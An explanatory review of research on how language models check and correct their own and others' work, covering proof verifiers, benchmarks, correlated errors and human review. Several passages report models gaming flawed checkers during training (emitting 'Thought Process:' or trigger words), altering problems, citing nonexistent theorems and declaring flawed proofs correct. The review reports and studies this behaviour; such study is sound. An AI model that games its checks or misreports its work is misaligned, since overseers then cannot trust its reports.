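Correcting an answer involves noticing that it is wrong, finding the mistake and repairing it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. Earlier work had found that models could repair an argument once someone pointed to the faulty step, but were poor at finding the step themselves.

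Samanta and colleagues had the model write its reasoning in steps, each a single observation, calculation or deduction, instead of in one long passage. The surrounding program numbers each step. If the final answer fails a check, the model looks for the first faulty step. The program then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains. This repeats until the answer passes, the model cannot find a fault, or the program reaches a set limit.

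The researchers tested the method on eight models and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. In one test, where a program that knew the correct answers told the model when it was wrong, the method improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20 to 40 per cent. Models located their mistakes more precisely in numbered steps than in continuous text, and this advantage was greater for larger models.

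That improvement depends on knowing the correct answers, so it measures how well the models locate and repair mistakes, but not how well they recognize that an answer is wrong. When the models also had to judge their own answers, the method still produced a net gain and beat other self-correction methods. But Samanta and colleagues identify recognizing wrong answers as the main weakness of self-correction, and report that existing systems can make more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

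### How DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs

In the early experiments, researchers prompted general-purpose models to check their own work. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it had trained specifically to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail.

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually train models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and many problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws, so they first trained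 a checker and then used it to train the model that writes proofs.

**Training the checker.** The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The checker then learned to list the faults in a proof and give it a score, with a reward of

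reward = 1 − |checker's score − experts' score|.

For example, if the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the checker gave it 1, the reward was 0.5. The reward was zero if the output did not follow the required format.

**Penalising invented faults.** This reward depends on the score alone, so a checker could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a 0 while listing faults it did not contain. To prevent this, experts also scored a set of the checker's analyses, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The team multiplied the checker's reward by the second model's rating. The analyses' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. However, the second model produced these quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that fit what that model rates highly.

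Shao and colleagues initially trained their proof-writing model, which they call the generator, with the checker's score as its reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Yet it could improve a proof when the checker supplied the criticism that it did not produce for itself.

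The team responded by making accurate self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and an analysis that ends in a score, and receives

reward = 0.76 × (checker's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the analysis).

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the checker's. The table below shows the incentives when the analysis gets full marks for quality.

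| Checker's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, and nothing if it rates it as correct. Fixing the proof brings a much higher reward, so the model's best strategy is to find and repair as many faults as it can before finishing.

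As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and experts needed more time to score its proofs. The team therefore automated the scoring by having the checker analyse each new proof many times. If an analysis reported a fault, the team repeated the second judging task several times and counted the analysis only if most runs confirmed the fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

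By the end, a single model could both write proofs and check them. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes an improved proof from each pair, and the new proofs join the collection.
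4. The process repeats up to 16 times, or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems it typically identified real faults in its own proofs.

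These self-verification results are much better than those of 2023, and human experts confirmed the final grades. However, the two contests contain only 18 problems, all with known solutions short enough for students to write in an exam. The word "typically" also means that the model could have accepted some wrong proofs.

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that work is correct only if the checks miss errors independently of one another. If each independent check had a 90 per cent chance of missing a particular error, the chance that all 64 missed it would be about 1 in 850. But if the error comes from a false claim that the model consistently rates as true, and the first check misses it, the other 63 are likely to miss it too.

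The model's standard of correctness also came from outside. Experts scored the first proofs and analyses, and later automatic labels extended their judgements. DeepSeek's results support the view that a model can learn from external verification to check its own proofs, but they do not show that it could have learned this alone.

### Learning to solve and learning to check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that language models that get better at solving mathematical problems do not reliably get better at spotting mistakes in their answers. People who improve at the first usually improve at the second too. The researchers took three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and trained one copy of each to solve mathematical problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. In both cases, a simple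 program worked out the reward by comparing the answers with reference solutions.

The researchers then asked the models to judge solutions written by a different model. The percentages below show how often they judged correctly.

| Size of model (parameters) | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
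| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training three models to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest one checked answers, made the middle one worse at checking and made the largest one better. Training them to check answers made all three better at both checking and solving, even though this training never rewarded a correct solution. Across six sets of problems, the largest model solved an average of 38.4 per cent after learning to check and 38.9 per cent after learning to solve. After learning to check, it also used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers.

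Models often write phrases such as "let me check" while solving a problem, but these are weak evidence of a real check. Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer. They attribute their own models' shorter solutions to fewer of these empty checks. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the effects may differ in size in the leading models.

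### How models compare with expert checkers

In July 2026 a group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well leading models check university-level mathematics (Kong, Wu et al., 2026, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*). The group assembled VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs written by language models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in each proof as fatal or recoverable. They read every proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because an early slip in notation may matter less than a gap several pages later.

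Each model had to judge whether a proof was valid and explain its verdict. Another model compared the explanation with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human reviewers 96.7 per cent of the time. The last column below counts a rejection only if the explanation was also judged correct.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
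|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh (OpenAI) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

A checker that accepted every proof would score 100 per cent in the first column and zero in the second, and a coin toss would score about 50 per cent in both. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer invalid proofs than a coin toss would have, but its verdicts still carried some information, since it accepted 96 per cent of valid proofs and only 62 per cent of invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh was stricter, but it accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs and rejected a fifth of the valid ones.

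In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5-xhigh was too strict, treating something harmless, such as a step that mathematicians conventionally omit, as a real error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning and 25 had structural faults such as an incomplete argument. Structural faults accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures in its own proofs, so avoiding a kind of mistake and recognising it in someone else's work seem to be partly separate skills.

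Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and checked proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems, using the models' own attempts and 91 proofs for them to check. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. Overall skill at checking was only weakly related to skill at proving. These correlations are rough because they are based on eleven models.

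Training improved checking here too. The group trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on about 2,000 expert assessments. Most of the proofs the experts assessed were flawed, so the model learned to reject too many. To correct this, the researchers added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. They then ran the trained checker eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it.

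On 94 proofs kept out of training, the checker rejected 85.0 per cent of invalid proofs, up from 51.6 per cent before training, and accepted 79.4 per cent of valid ones. On the same set, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 80.0 per cent of invalid proofs and accepted 63.2 per cent of valid ones, but the checker had the advantage of having trained on proofs of the same kind, assessed by the same group of experts. Requiring eight acceptances instead of one raised the checker's rejection rate for invalid proofs from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent and lowered its acceptance rate for valid ones by two percentage points.

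### A checker whose acceptances all held up

A system called QED had a much better record on research mathematics. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts or groups of experts for problems with no known solution and received 18 research projects. QED solved five without human guidance. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked all 214 attempted proofs in the analysis of QED's checker. The checker accepted 17, and experts later confirmed all 17.

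QED's checker starts with a fresh context, so it sees the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning that led to them. It then works through a fixed list of tasks:

1. Compare the problem with the claim in the proof, word by word, and reject any change.
2. Confirm that the proof covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument.
3. Look up each cited theorem and confirm that the source contains it in exactly that form.
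4. Check that the smaller claims in the proof add up to the main one.
5. Apply any extra rules that experts have supplied.
6. Check every step in detail, but only if the proof has passed everything so far.

Each task responds to a failure that An and colleagues had seen in earlier trials. Models altered problems to make them easier, cited theorems that did not exist and called the hardest step "clearly" true. QED therefore requires the proof writer to mark the most difficult original steps and write them out in full detail. In a trial without this rule, the writer completed the easy half of an argument but only sketched the hard half.

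QED's record seems to conflict with VerifierBench, where the same family of models accepted over a quarter of invalid proofs. The results differ partly because they measure different things. VerifierBench measures how many invalid proofs a checker accepts, while the QED result measures how many accepted proofs are valid. A very strict checker can do well on the QED measure by accepting few proofs, and An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs, some of which may have been correct.

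That explanation is not enough by itself. If only 100 of the 214 proofs were invalid, a checker with GPT-5.5-xhigh's record on VerifierBench would have accepted about 27 of them, but QED's checker accepted none. QED's invalid proofs were probably easier to reject, because some were attempts at famous open problems on which the system made little progress. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, selected proofs that were hard to judge by having a smaller model check each candidate several times and keeping those that received mixed verdicts. QED's checklist must also have helped somewhat, but An and colleagues could not measure how much, because running the system without each part in turn would have given the volunteer experts too many proofs to read.

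Seventeen proofs is also a small sample. If one in ten of the proofs that QED's checker accepts were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about one time in six. The result shows that a carefully designed checker can be useful at the frontier of research, but it does not show that the checker never accepts a wrong proof.

### Grading partly correct proofs

A verdict of valid or invalid leaves out how serious a fault is, which matters to a teacher or a competition judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models as graders. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lose a solution a particular number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

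Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, every language model tested on these solutions scored below 0.70, a level some education researchers consider acceptable for automatic marking. When the models had only the problem and the solution to grade, the best score was 0.53.

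Most people who ask a model to check a new proof have no marking scheme to give it, because none exists for an unsolved problem. The model has to work out what a correct proof needs and then judge whether this one qualifies.

Several models also gave marks that were too high, even with a marking scheme. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave on average 2.15 points too many, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.38 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. These figures already use the most common of 16 grades from each model. Repeated grading improved agreement by only about 5 per cent compared with grading once, partly because the researchers had set the temperature low and the grades varied little.

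Ospanov and colleagues did better by changing the procedure. Their program prompts the model to write a defence of every possible grade, then to rate how fair each defence is, making more attempts on the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution for comparison, so it does not help with new problems. The errors were also planted, and in only six problems, so the scores may differ for mistakes that arise naturally.

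### Checking the work of other models

The studies of expert agreement mostly asked models to check proofs that someone else had written. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared checking others' work with self-verification. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems ranging from sudoku to factual questions. Each model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family (a developer's series of models in different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3), and those of models in other families.

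The researchers measured a checker's benefit by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and 75 per cent of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. A user could expect this improvement by asking for new answers until the checker accepted one. In trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, the predicted gains closely tracked the real ones.

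Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from self-verification. Compared with weaker solvers, they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

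Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The more alike the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. This fits the idea that a model is more easily persuaded by reasoning that resembles its own. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' average accuracy by 35.4 percentage points and improved their checks of solutions from other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own mistakes.

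Some of the difference in gain could arise even without a bias towards familiar reasoning. A model that already answers 90 per cent of questions correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points from any checker, whereas a strong model that checks weaker ones from other families has much more room to help. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any checker to spot, because the model has already solved the easy problems.

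Some models also check their work before they finish an answer. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check may add little if the model has already caught the errors it can catch. The phrases alone don't show whether it has, because there is evidence that many such passages have no effect on the answer.

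QED's developers had the same problem in their earliest trials, when one model wrote and checked proofs in separate conversations and often missed subtle flaws in its own work. Yet GPT-5.5 did both jobs in the 214 attempts with no known false acceptance. A stricter procedure may therefore be another way to reduce the bias, besides using a different model as the checker. QED can also assign writing and checking to models from different companies, but An and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two arrangements.

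In Lu and colleagues' tests, checking helped most with sudoku, logic puzzles and school-level mathematics, where a model can test an answer against the conditions in the question. It helped least with factual questions. To confirm the date of a treaty from memory, a model needs the same knowledge it needed to give the date. A second model can therefore correct the first only if it knows something the first does not.

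## How much does an imperfect check help?

When a checker accepts an answer, the chance that the answer is right depends on both the checker and how often the solver was right in the first place.

### The share of accepted answers that are right

Three quantities are enough to work it out:

- s, the share of the solver's answers that are right;
- a, the share of right answers that the checker accepts;
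- b, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Of all the answers, the checker accepts a fraction s × a that are right and a fraction (1 − s) × b that are wrong. Therefore

share of accepted answers that are right = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

For example, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 78.9 per cent of valid proofs and 26.7 per cent of invalid ones in the tests described in the previous section. The table shows what a checker with those rates does with 1,000 answers.

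| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 710 | 27 | 96% |
| 500 | 395 | 134 | 75% |
| 100 | 79 | 240 | 25% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. But on problems the solver usually gets wrong, most of the answers it accepts are wrong, because there are so many more wrong answers to let through.

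The same results are quicker to calculate with odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a ÷ b, which is about 3 for this checker. Even odds become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. False acceptances affect this multiplier more than false rejections do. Accepting every right answer would raise it only to 3.7, while halving false acceptances would raise it to about 6.

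The rates a and b also depend on the solver and the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' mistakes. In one of these, Zhou and colleagues found that a checker with no reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weak solver's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong solver's. The checker also rejected 49 per cent of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on one set of problems can therefore make a checker look much better than it will be on harder ones.

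### Requiring several acceptances

Pessimistic checking runs the checker several times and accepts an answer only if every pass accepts it. If the passes err independently, n passes accept a fraction aⁿ of the right answers and bⁿ of the wrong ones. Three passes of the checker above would accept 49 per cent of right answers and 1.9 per cent of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, that is 49 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 25 per cent with one pass to 74 per cent with three, but the checker now rejects about half of the right answers. A majority vote of three passes would accept 89 of the right answers but also 158 wrong ones.

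Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this approach on proofs. They argue that a single pass often misses errors but that an objection is usually well founded, so one objection should outweigh several acceptances. Majority voting made almost no difference in their trials.

In the paper's most efficient method, the model reads the whole proof, then each half separately, then each quarter, and the program rejects the proof as soon as any pass finds a fault. On 1,000 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66 per cent (calculated from the published scores) to 81.6 per cent. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7 to 85.0 per cent. The multiplier a ÷ b therefore rose from about 2.7 to 4.6.

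Some of the "correct" proofs that the method rejected were wrong. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the human graders had passed. In nine, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed, in nine it found a minor one, and in two its objection was baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Pessimistic checking therefore suits strong checkers better than weak ones, because one baseless objection is enough to reject a correct answer.

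Huang and colleagues also used the method to guide a solver. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its work until 12 repeated checks accepted it, which took ten times as much computation as answering directly. With the method that divides the proof, it scored 22 and used nearly eight times as much computation as answering directly. The exam has only six problems, so these scores are a rough guide.

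### Why checks make the same mistakes

The calculation for three passes assumed that they err independently, which in practice they do not. One pass of the checker that Kong and colleagues trained accepted 23 per cent of invalid proofs. If eight passes erred independently, all eight would accept about 0.0008 per cent of invalid proofs, but in the test all eight accepted 15 per cent.

Different checkers may still fail on the same difficult cases, as separately written programs have. Engineers once proposed running several such programs and comparing the outputs, on the assumption that different programmers would make different mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most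 of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem among language models. He asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. He then measured how closely the models' errors matched, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average across all pairs of models was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

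effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so their unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than one from independent judges would be.

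Kohli's questions differ from proofs in that people often disagree about what a sentence implies, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the panel also had about two effective votes when it judged which of two responses was better, a task on which it was much more accurate.

Developers can test whether a checker shares a solver's blind spots. A lenient checker accepts many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, so a high rate of false acceptance alone does not show that the blind spots are shared. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, distinguishes leniency from shared blind spots by having six models judge the wrong answers of all six. If a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than its general leniency predicts, a different model would probably be a better checker.

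### Drawing more candidates

When a checker rejects an answer, the solver can try again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that more attempts can't make up for a weak solver if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Each new attempt at a problem has the same chance of being right as the last one, and the checker has the same chance of accepting a wrong answer. The share of accepted answers that are right therefore stays the same for that problem, however many attempts the solver makes.

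When a set of problems mixes easy and hard ones, extra attempts lower that share. Suppose a solver faces 50 easy problems, on which 90 per cent of its attempts are right, and 50 hard ones, on which 1 per cent are right. The checker has the same error rates as before, and the solver stops work on a problem once the checker accepts an answer.

| | One attempt at each problem | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
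| Right answers accepted | 36 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 50 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 71% | 50% |

The extra attempts add 14 right answers and about 36 wrong ones. The checker accepts answers to most of the easy problems straight away, so the answers it accepts later are mostly wrong answers to hard problems.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, used the benchmark's original tests as the checker, and used the much larger set of tests described earlier to find out which programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

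The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When the researchers counted the harm of a faulty program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. A sound checker removes this problem, because b is then zero and further attempts can only help.

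Signs of this appeared before 2024. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a program could check a model's final answers but not its reasoning. About 8 per cent of the model's ordinary correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. The researchers estimated that the figure was 30 per cent for problems where a majority vote failed but one of 256 attempts reached the correct answer.

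Later work has supported the result. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Rajan in which a program searched for wrong repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5 per cent when it could keep trying. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Dorner and colleagues, which found that the accuracy a solver can reach through repeated attempts depends on how the checker performs at its strictest, when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Small trials cannot predict that accuracy.

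Lu and colleagues calculate the gain from one round of checking. Their figure held up over ten attempts, but it may mislead when a solver makes many more. In the example above, the one-round calculation puts the share of accepted answers that are right at 71 per cent, but the true figure with unlimited attempts is 50 per cent.

### Training a system against a checker

Checkers can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average reward is a for right answers and b for wrong ones, a difference of a − b. For the checker above, the difference is 0.789 − 0.267 = 0.522, about half what a perfect checker would give.

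If the checker's mistakes are random, training usually still improves the model, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. One model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when every reward was correct. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 per cent.

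A checker's mistake does far more damage when the model can trigger it reliably. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". A model trained with the correct checker solved 85.6 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, but one trained with the flawed checker solved 0.6 per cent. Training had made the word more likely because answers containing it were rewarded even when they were wrong. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

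Models also learn to exploit accidental flaws in checkers. Some language models used as checkers will approve a response that contains only a colon or a phrase that usually introduces an argument. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against such a checker, 94 per cent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Conventional checking programs can have similar flaws. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model had to work out a general rule from examples, but the program tested only whether the model's labels were right. The trained models often listed the labels one by one without finding a rule.

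A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate during training. If almost no ordinary answers consist of a colon, the flaw adds almost nothing to b at the start, but b can approach 100 per cent once the model learns to answer with a colon. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and comparing the rewards with those from a more trustworthy check.

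Repairing the known flaws helps but may leave others. Li, Wu and Liu retrained checkers on the phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses of this kind in their tests. A new search then found other phrases that the repaired checkers accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time. Most of this evidence comes from small models working on mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the details may differ for the largest systems.

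### What human reviewers miss

The same formula applies to the mistakes people make as checkers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 people online and showed each a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement of it with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

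The last column below gives a ÷ b, counting "no error" as an acceptance. A "no error" verdict multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by this ratio.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Multiplier if they reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.5 |

If half of all explanations had a step missing and the rest were sound, only 58 per cent of those that passed such a review would be sound. Missing steps are probably harder to notice because the reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Models given the same task also overlooked missing steps more often than other errors, so a model may not catch the ones that human reviewers overlook. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered model reasoning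 that Park and colleagues examined.

The tone of an explanation affected how closely people read it. Confident wording reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording, although it barely changed how much people said they trusted the system. Participants who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. The participants were non-specialists giving quick answers about moral questions, so an expert reading a proof or a program should do better, though a polished presentation can mislead experts too.

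In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same economic theory problem under three procedures. The procedure with no outside check produced the most finished-looking document. In another, a model from OpenAI tried to refute Claude's claims, which exposed three false ones. This was a single problem, and Koren presents the mathematics as unverified, but it shows why a reviewer should ask how a document was checked before judging how convincing it is.

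### When there is too much to review

Reviewers can only catch mistakes in work they have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had called for doubling productivity with the help of AI. Developers there submit work as pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can examine before they take effect. AI tools came to write about 90 per cent of these pull requests.

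The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

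The company kept up mainly by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and later it let an AI reviewer approve some changes automatically. Review did not get faster. AI-written changes were larger and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI also removes a source of independent judgement, especially if the AI is related to the model that wrote the code.

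Public projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. For contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the rate of human review fell below 30 per cent. However, their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

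*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. These joint pull requests went through faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was the opposite for work written by people alone. Some of these changes may have been trivial, but maintainers would be mistaken to assume that somebody has read every change.

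### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth using if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the right answers it rejects plus the cost of running it. At the error rates used in this section, the checker handles 1,000 answers as follows.

| Right answers among the 1,000 | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 73 | 190 |
| 500 | 367 | 106 |
| 100 | 660 | 21 |

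When the solver is already right 90 per cent of the time, the checker rejects more right answers than wrong ones. If the rejected answers are lost, the check is worth using only when a wrong answer does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A company might use the check for changes to a payment system but not for suggested email subject lines. The threshold is lower if a person or a second attempt can recover the rejected answers, since rejecting a right answer then only wastes some time.

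When the solver is right 10 per cent of the time, the check removes most of the wrong answers with little downside. But it accepts 240 wrong answers along with 79 right ones. Acting on them without further review makes sense only if the benefit of a right answer is more than three times the harm of a wrong one, as it might be when a failed attempt has almost no consequences.

The same check can be very useful if a person or a sound checker examines whatever it accepts. It would reduce the number of proofs a mathematician has to read to find a correct one from about ten to about four. Because the check rejects some correct proofs, the solver would have to write about 13 proofs, instead of 10, for each correct one she finds. This tradeoff is worthwhile when computing time is plentiful and the mathematician's time is scarce.

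## How is consistency tested, and what does it show?

A system is consistent if it gives the same or compatible answers each time it attempts the same problem or an equivalent one. Unlike a checker, which judges one answer at a time, a consistency test compares several answers from the same system, so it can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to repeat the task. Suppose a driver asks a route planner for the shortest distance from a hotel to an airport and gets 31 kilometres, then asks again and gets 34. The map has not changed, so at least one answer is wrong. The driver could also test consistency by rewording the request, such as by typing the airport's code instead of its name.

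In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the problem in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, doubling the length of every road on the map must double the shortest distance, and closing a road can't reduce it. The fourth test asks related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. For example, the shortest distance from the hotel to the airport can't exceed the distance from the hotel to the station plus the distance from the station to the airport.

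Researchers usually score repeated and reworded tasks by counting successes, which requires an answer key. Metamorphic and logical tests don't need one, because they check how answers relate to each other. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of self-driving software, which other researchers had tested by rotating, blurring and brightening images.

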